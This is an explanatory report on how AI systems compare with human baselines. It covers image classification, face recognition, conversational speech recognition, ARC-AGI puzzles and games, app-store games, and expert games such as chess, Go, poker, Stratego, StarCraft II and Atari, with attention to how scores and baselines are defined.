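| Best person on the original set (E) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Lowest-scoring person (A) | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best model of 2020 (FixResNeXt) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

On the original pictures, the best model scores within the human range. On the new ones, its score drops by about 6 points, below those of all five people, whose scores hardly change. The two sets look like the same task to a person, so the models must have depended on something specific to the original collection. The best model's score dropped even though it had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

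Three of the five people had reviewed the labels of the test pictures earlier in the project, which could have helped them, so they waited six months before training. The other two had never seen the pictures and also beat the best model, although one did so by only 0.2 points on the original set.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) tested two newer models on the original pictures, and both beat person E, whose score was 97.4% after further corrections to the labels. Person E was still slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0%. Reviewers found that nearly half of the top models' supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a person. Five researchers with two months' practice are unlikely to represent the best that people can do, and Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise their scores.

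### Distorted and unusual pictures

ImageNetV2 differs only subtly from the original. Robert Geirhos and colleagues have spent years testing larger changes, such as adding noise, blurring pictures, removing colour and reducing pictures to outlines.

A 2018 experiment used pictures in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22% for a standard ResNet-50 network. When the researchers retrained the network on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its figure rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came mostly from the training pictures, and the network's design did not prevent it from using shape.

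Training on distorted pictures had limited benefits. In related work, networks trained on one kind of noise could recognise objects through that noise better than people could, but they did very badly with another kind that looks almost the same to people.

By 2021 the difference in accuracy had mostly gone. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave about 85,000 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models did better than people on most of the sets. However, the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and would probably have scored higher with unlimited time. The researchers kept the display short to limit people to a first glance, because most of the networks also process a picture in a single pass. The models' preference for texture has also weakened. In 2023 Google reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters chose shape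 87% of the time.

### Counting shared mistakes

A person and a machine that each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly might fail on the same ten pictures or on ten different ones. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two systems that are usually right will usually agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 pictures and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82.

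Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, κ is 0 if the two agree on 82 pictures and 1 if they fail on exactly the same ten. If they never fail on the same picture, they agree on 80 and κ is about −0.11.

The 2014 ImageNet results contain enough detail to work out κ for Karpathy and GoogLeNet. He got 76 pictures wrong, the network got 102 wrong, and 30 of these were the same pictures. With unrelated mistakes, they would have shared only about five. They agreed on 92.1% of the pictures, and the expected agreement was 88.8%, so

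κ = (0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.3

Some of that overlap comes from problems with the test rather than with vision. About five of the 1,500 official labels were wrong, and other pictures contained so many objects that nobody could tell which one the label referred to.

Surprisingly, the same calculation for Karpathy and the second person, on the 204 pictures they both labelled, gives a κ of about 0.23. Karpathy's mistakes overlapped with the network's about as much as with the other person's. Only five pictures were mislabelled by both people, so the difference between 0.23 and the network's 0.3 is not meaningful. The two people's mistakes probably overlapped so little partly because the second person often missed categories that Karpathy had learned to look for.

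Geirhos and colleagues avoid this problem by using 16 everyday categories, such as bears and bicycles, which nobody has to memorise. In 2020 they found that different people got the same images wrong much more often than expected by chance, and so did different networks, but the overlap between people's and networks' mistakes was only a little above chance. In the 2021 study, the best models had caught up with people in accuracy, but their mistakes still overlapped with people's clearly less than people's did with each other's.

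This is possible because an ordinary photograph usually contains several clues to the same answer. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows a cat's outline and fur, and often a sofa. A network can use whichever clues best predict the labels in its training data, while people seem to depend mainly on shape. Both methods work when the clues agree, but they fail on different pictures when the clues disagree. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, nine of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong showed dogs, and the other showed a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects. The two groups had only two pictures in common, both of which contained dogs.

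### Faces

When judges make different mistakes, one may catch what another misses. The best evidence for this comes from a face recognition experiment that also covered most of the range of human ability.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 184 people and four algorithms. The people included forensic examiners, whose detailed comparisons can support a legal case; reviewers, who make faster comparisons for the police; and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability with faces, usually without training. Fingerprint examiners and students served as comparison groups.

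Everyone saw the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very difficult, and rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

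| People (number) | Median score | Algorithm with the nearest score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners (57) | 0.93 | 0.96 (second of 2017) |
| Reviewers (30) | 0.87 | 0.85 (first of 2017) |
| Super-recognisers (13) | 0.83 | 0.85 (first of 2017) |
| Fingerprint examiners (53) | 0.76 | 0.76 (2016) |
| Students (31) | 0.68 | 0.68 (2015) |

In two years, algorithms went from the level of an average student to slightly above that of a typical forensic examiner. But 35% of the examiners still did better than the best algorithm, and some people made no mistakes. Students took the test in one session while the other groups had three months, so the students may have scored lower partly because they had less time.

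Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings. Averaging four examiners' ratings also gave 1.0, so adding the algorithm helped about as much as adding three more examiners. NIST, the US standards institute that led the study, announced that the best results came from one examiner working with one top algorithm, though the four examiners had matched that score. Averaging an examiner's rating with the 2015 algorithm's brought no improvement.

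The order of the human groups is less certain than the table suggests. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on another difficult matching test, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%, but the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The order may also depend on how each group uses the rating scale. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used the whole scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident ratings. Under the 2018 scoring rule, a confident mistake usually lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

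Results from recent official tests are harder to compare with human performance. NIST now tests how well an algorithm can find one face in a gallery that can hold photographs of millions of people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that gave a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the same series of tests, though this is the company's own account of its product.

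Machines far exceed people in the speed and scale of such searches. No person could look through millions of faces, and no human baseline exists. The accuracy figures can't be compared with the 2018 scores, however, because those 20 pairs were chosen to be difficult and many of the photographs in NIST's galleries are not difficult.

People still have to check the results in police work, where the software typically returns a list of the most similar faces even if the right person isn't in the gallery. On a test modelled on similar checks by passport officers, even super-recognisers scored only 76%, while examiners scored 69% and students 46%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches, as of March 2026. Such arrests can happen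 even when the software has a very low error rate in NIST's tests, because they also depend on the quality of the photograph and on what the police do with the list.

### Telephone conversations

Researchers score speech recognition by the word error rate. They line up the transcript with a reference version and count the words that are wrong (S), missing (D) or added (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / number of words in the reference

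If the speaker said "she said that he was in the car" and the transcript has "she said he is in the car now", one word is missing, one is wrong and one is added. That is three errors in eight words, or 37.5%.

The classic test of speech recognition uses recorded American telephone calls. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss a set topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives chat freely. For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no clear source, so they measured the rate themselves. They added the test recordings to the normal weekly work of Microsoft's professional transcribers without telling them. Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition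 by Humans and Machines*, checked the result at IBM with three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work and a fourth who corrected their transcripts.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's least accurate transcriber, before checking | 6.1 | 8.7 |
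| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's claim of human parity on Switchboard is based on a difference of 0.1 percentage points in error rate, or about 21 words out of 21,400. Whether the claim holds depends on which human transcriber the system is compared with. It made fewer errors than one of IBM's three transcribers did before their transcripts were checked, but more than the other two. On CallHome, even IBM's least accurate transcriber, before any correction, made fewer errors than either company's system.

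Both human figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. Microsoft's figure shows what a customer would get from an ordinary transcription service, while IBM's shows what good transcribers can do when they listen to the recording three or four times and spend 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. The machines also had an advantage on Switchboard, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appeared in the training data.

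The kinds of mistake also differed. On CallHome, IBM's best human transcriber left out "it" 15 times and its system did so 46 times. Microsoft found that its system and its transcribers made broadly similar errors, except on hesitations such as "um" and signs of listening such as "uh-huh". People rarely confuse the two, because "um" means that the speaker wants to continue and "uh-huh" means that the listener is happy to let them.

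### Noise, accents and overlapping voices

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2017, but careful comparisons with people under difficult conditions are still rare. In 2024 Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff tested native British English listeners against several systems on speech with added noise and speech recorded through face masks. The listeners beat every system except the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, which did better than they did in every condition except the background noise of a pub, perhaps because that noise contains other voices.

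Good average results can also hide large differences between speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large American companies on interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, and the researchers did not compare them with a separate group of human listeners. People also make more mistakes with unfamiliar accents, so researchers setting a fair baseline for accented speech would have to state whether the listeners knew the accent.

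The comparison between machines and people is least settled for overlapping speech. The telephone recordings kept the two sides of each call on separate channels, so the systems and the transcribers usually didn't have to separate two voices. With a single microphone at a family dinner, the listener has to work out who is speaking as well as what they say. The basic word error rate doesn't measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker.

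## Unfamiliar puzzles and games that untrained adults solve

The networks that matched people on ImageNet had first trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a score earned this way mostly measures practice. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the rating doesn't show that the first is the better learner. A program that has played millions of practice games can beat both at chess and still be unable to play draughts.

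Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Measuring this requires tasks that nobody has practised and that depend only on knowledge almost everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can move or collide. Such tasks can't give adults and machines the same starting point, because adults have had decades of experience with objects.

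### A grid puzzle

Chollet published a set of such puzzles in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. An easy, made-up one might go like this:

- **Example 1.** The first grid has a red 2×2 square on the left and a blue 3×3 square on the right, on a black background. In the second grid, only the blue square remains.
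- **Example 2.** The first grid has a green 4×4 square on the left, the same blue square on the right and a yellow 2×2 square at the bottom. Only the green square remains.
- **Question.** A new grid has a green 2×2 square, a red 3×3 square, a blue 4×4 square and a yellow 5×5 square. What should it turn into?

After the first example, the rule could be "keep the blue square" or "keep the square on the right". The second example rules out both, because the same blue square disappears. The rule is to keep the largest square, so the answer is a black grid with only the yellow square, in its original place. Unlike the children in the matrix task, solvers have to produce the whole answer themselves, so guessing is almost useless.

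### What "solved by humans" means

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. Ordinary adults scored lower in *H-ARC* (2024), which recruited people online to try the public puzzles. The 784 people given puzzles from the 400-puzzle training set averaged 76%, and the 948 given puzzles from the harder 400-puzzle evaluation set averaged 64%. About ten to twelve people tried each puzzle, and 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person.

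ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and says the new puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes 407 people who tried candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, for $115–150 plus $5 per correct answer. They averaged about 60%, but at least two people solved each puzzle in the final test.

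These two results are compatible because between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. If ten people try a puzzle that only 30% of people can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is about 85%. "100% solvable by humans" therefore describes the combined success of a group on puzzles selected because some of its members solved them. The 60% figure is the better baseline for judging whether a machine beats an ordinary adult.

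### Machine scores on the grid puzzles

The winners of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry scored 53.5% using a neural network that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 97.5% for that model in July 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. In December ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for $30 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The best machines therefore overtook the average test-taker between December and July.

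Developers can't see the private puzzles, so their models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones. A developer could therefore have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These match the colour code in ARC files, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC.

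This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it does not show how much that raised its score. If most of the rise came from practice on similar puzzles, the test no longer measures what Chollet designed it to measure.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. A later level adds a second mirror line that the player can move.

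The score depends on how many actions the machine needs to complete a level:

level score = (human baseline / machine's actions)²

As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, for a total of 21. A machine that matches the baseline on four levels, needs twice the actions on the fifth and never finishes the sixth scores

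(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 54%

A level completed unusually efficiently can score up to 115%, which helps make up for a lower score on another level, but no game can score above 100%. Time spent thinking does not lower the score.

Under this formula, a machine that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, so the score is not the share of games solved. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto takes that model's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, which doesn't follow. He also writes that people reliably score above 90%, but the human data contradict this.

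The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, in which players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. The private games are harder. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the official formula. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed.

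The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes anyone who got stuck, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player, who is better than the typical player overall. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, which was even stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* therefore gives slightly different launch scores, the best of which is 0.37%.

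The table shows official scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model and harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

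### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind those moves. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

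ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to make the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether that setup relied on an older type of interface that lacked useful features.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long games. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, much higher than its best score with the standard harness.

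Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 62.7% can be compared with Opus 5's 30.2% and the 0.5% from March, because those models also used the standard harness. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions.

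The 99.9% also seems the fairer figure to compare with people's scores, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize objects to harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, and has good evidence that these don't generalise. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while in another the model scored 0% with or without it. But the adapter contains no strategies for these games, only general ways of remembering what happened.

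With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize says that Astra meets the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

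### What the machine sees, and what it has practised

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, while the official harness gives models a grid of numbers as text. Han and colleagues found that replacing the text with pictures raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 47.3%. Their full harness, which also stores every past frame and lets the model look back and zoom in, raised it to 99%. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score with 57% fewer actions than the human baseline.

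The pictures may have helped mainly by saving space. Each frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text but only about 300 as an image, so a long game fills the model's memory much more slowly with images. When the researchers switched the full harness back to text, the model did about as well as with pictures. They also warn that both models came out after the public games and could have been trained on them.

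A model could also have been trained on similar games without seeing the actual ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that training on similar games may explain part of the gain, though one small benchmark can't establish it. A similar test of Astra would help show how much of its score comes from learning during the games.

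### Games adapted from app stores

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, tested models on games that people already play for fun. They chose 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, had a language model write simplified versions, then play-tested and corrected these. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played all 100 and were given a description of each game. The game paused after every second of play so that the model could choose its next moves.

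The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models did about as badly at games that needed little timing or coordination, so slow reactions probably don't explain the gap. The models did worst at games that depend on memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

The 8.5% needs careful reading, because it is a geometric mean. For 100 games, this means multiplying all the scores together and taking the hundredth root, which makes very low scores count heavily. The human median on each game is 100 and the lowest possible score is 1. A model that equalled the median person on 65 games and got the minimum on the other 35 would therefore score

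100^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 20

The real models scored near the minimum on 30–40% of the games, and usually between 10 and 30 on those where they made progress. They did much worse than ordinary players, but their average score makes the gap on a typical game look larger than it was.

Newer results are much better. In October 2026, Han and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol with their harness had beaten the human median on the ten public AI GameStore games. Ten games are a small sample, and they could have been in the model's training data. The other 90 are private, so testing the same system on them would better show whether it can learn an unfamiliar game as well as an ordinary adult.

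## Board games, card games and video games with expert players

Unlike the people who tried ARC-AGI-3, who had never seen its games before, chess and Go players may have practised for decades. Their results against each other put beginners and champions on one rating scale. A program that plays enough rated opponents can be rated on the same scale, so these games give the clearest comparisons between machines and people.

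### How a program chooses a move

Chess programs combine search and evaluation, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen explain in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). Search means working through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Evaluation means estimating how far ahead one side is in the positions where the search stops, usually measured in pawns.

Suppose White can either take a pawn or castle. After the capture, one black reply leaves White a pawn ahead (+1) and another wins White's queen (−8). After castling, the two replies lead to 0 and +0.5. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so the capture is worth −8 and castling is worth 0, and the program castles. If it examined castling first, it can stop examining the capture as soon as it finds the reply that wins the queen, because no other reply can raise the capture's value above −8. This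 shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of computation.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so checking every sequence of four moves (two by each player) means examining about 1.5 million positions. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, which raises the total to nearly 4 billion. Go positions are also harder to evaluate, because all the stones are alike and a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

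IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers and several grandmasters wrote by hand the rules it used to evaluate positions, including rules about the king's safety.

### How self-play replaced human knowledge

DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The 2016 version first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with only the rules and no human games. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

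For each position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability that each move is the best one, P, and a prediction of the result. The search repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average predicted result after that move so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries in this position, and c sets how much to favour less explored moves. Take c as 1 and N as 100. A move with a Q of 0.60, a P of 0.5 and 80 tries gets 0.66. Another with a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and only 9 tries gets 0.80, so the search looks at the second move next, although the first has done better so far.

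The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose, along with the results of the finished games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-coded rules for evaluating positions with a neural network too.

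### The matches against people

| Game | Program | Human opponents | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Chinook, 1994 | Marion Tinsley, the dominant player for 40 years | 6 draws, then Tinsley withdrew | Champion |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Champion |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol, a leading professional | 4–1 | Top professional |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | Superhuman |
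| Two-player poker | Libratus, 2017 | Four professionals | Won over 120,000 hands | Superhuman |
| Six-player poker | Pluribus, 2019 | Groups of professionals | Won over 10,000 hands | Superhuman |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, 2019 | OG, the world champion team | 2–0 | Top professional, with restricted rules |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked online players | Rated above 99.8% of them | Professional |
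| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | 82 online players | Top 10% | Strong amateur |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Superhuman |

Some of the most famous results are among the weakest evidence. Marion Tinsley beat the draughts program Chinook in 1992, and their 1994 match didn't show who was better because he withdrew due to illness. In 2007, Chinook's developers at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the program can use that proof to avoid ever losing.

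Deep Blue won by a single point over six games, which could easily happen between equal players. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. He complained that he had not been able to study the new version's games, and IBM turned down his request for a rematch. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) instead dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's rating came from a separate list for computers, so the 51-point lead is weak evidence by itself. But the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, also lost a match 4–2 that year to another program, Deep Fritz, and chess programs are now far stronger than people.

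Three wins against Ke Jie are also too few to prove superiority, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses a later result. In October 2017, a version trained only by self-play won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If the earlier version could beat him in more than 11% of games, the later one should beat him in more than half. The earlier version very likely met that threshold, since it beat him 3–0.

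### Poker, Diplomacy and Stratego

Poker players cannot see each other's hands, whereas chess and Go players can see the whole board. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn what a bet means, so good players sometimes bet with weak hands. The best strategy therefore assigns probabilities to actions, such as raising with a certain hand three times out of four.

Many poker programs find these probabilities with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, the program calculates how much better or worse each other action would have done and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its "regret". It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. In a two-player game, the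 program's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can expect to win in the long run.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum post on the history of such programs, describes steady progress in Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. In 1997 a program called Loki played better than the average person. In 2015 Cepheus came so close to perfect play in the two-player version with fixed bets that the post calls it unbeatable. Libratus then won at the harder version, in which players can bet any amount. To reduce the effect of luck, its opponents played in pairs, and one member of each pair held the cards that Libratus had against the other.

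In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, making and breaking alliances, then move their armies at the same time. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents were mostly keen amateurs, so the result doesn't show how it would do against the best players. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero's success depended more on its tactics than on its messages, and that people were better at persuasion and deception.

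Machines took longer to play Stratego well. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em, and the usual poker methods can't handle that many. Google DeepMind (2022) announced in December that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. It had won 84% of its games against people there, according to ForkLog. That put it at expert level, but still behind the best people.

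Ataraxos overtook them in 2025. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained it by self-play and added a second network that predicts the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program generates many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its options against each, and raises the probability of choosing the moves that did best. The main advance was in the training. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. The researchers reduced this cycling by making large changes under strong constraints early in training and smaller changes under weaker constraints later.

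The match conditions favoured Niemeijer in some ways. The 20 games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Stratego involves enough chance that strong players regularly lose games to weaker ones, so a score of 85% (counting draws as half) is very unusual. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 4,000. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, compared with the millions that Sokota and colleagues estimate for earlier efforts.

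### Reaction speed and the view of the map

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are played in real time, so a machine might win by clicking faster instead of planning better. In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and commands an army of dozens of units. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. It averaged fewer actions per minute than they did, but critics pointed out that it could make more than 1,000 precise actions a minute in short bursts. It also received information about everything visible on the map at once, while people have to move a camera to see different parts. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, later beat a version that had to use a camera.

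DeepMind published results for a more restricted version in October 2019. It used a camera view and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, which made the test much fairer. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five received the state of the game directly as data, and OpenAI gave it an average reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, similar to a person's. It had trained on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. The match against OG allowed only 17 of the more than 100 characters, which made much of the professionals' experience irrelevant. OpenAI Five won 2–0, but a team would beat an equal opponent by that score about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that it was the stronger team. Better evidence came from the following days, when OpenAI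 let the public play and the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports many more games against top players, in a simpler real-time strategy game. Its program, trained in seven days on four graphics processors, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score corresponds to a lead of about 180 Elo points.

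### Atari scores

For Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s, researchers usually compared programs with a single human tester instead of a ranked population. They express the result as a human-normalised score, which applies the usual correction for guessing, with random button presses counted as chance. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the machine 2,100, the machine's human-normalised score is 200%.

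In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%, it scored about 2,500% on Video Pinball and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb past several dangers to fetch a key before earning any points. Random attempts almost never get that far, so the program had no successes to learn from.

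An average can hide failures like this when a few scores are enormous. A program that scores 2,500% on one game and 10% on nine others averages 259%, even though it is far worse than the tester at those nine. DeepMind's MuZero averaged about 5,000% over 57 games in 2019 but scored no points on two of them. A median is better, but it can still hide failures on nearly half the games. The number of games on which the machine beats the tester is more informative. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the tester on all 57.

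The human tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN trained for the equivalent of 38 days, more than 450 times as long. Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the tester's score at Skiing. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero played each game for two hours, about as long as the tester had, and its median score over 26 games was slightly above the tester's. The tester still had the advantage of prior knowledge, such as what keys and ladders are for.

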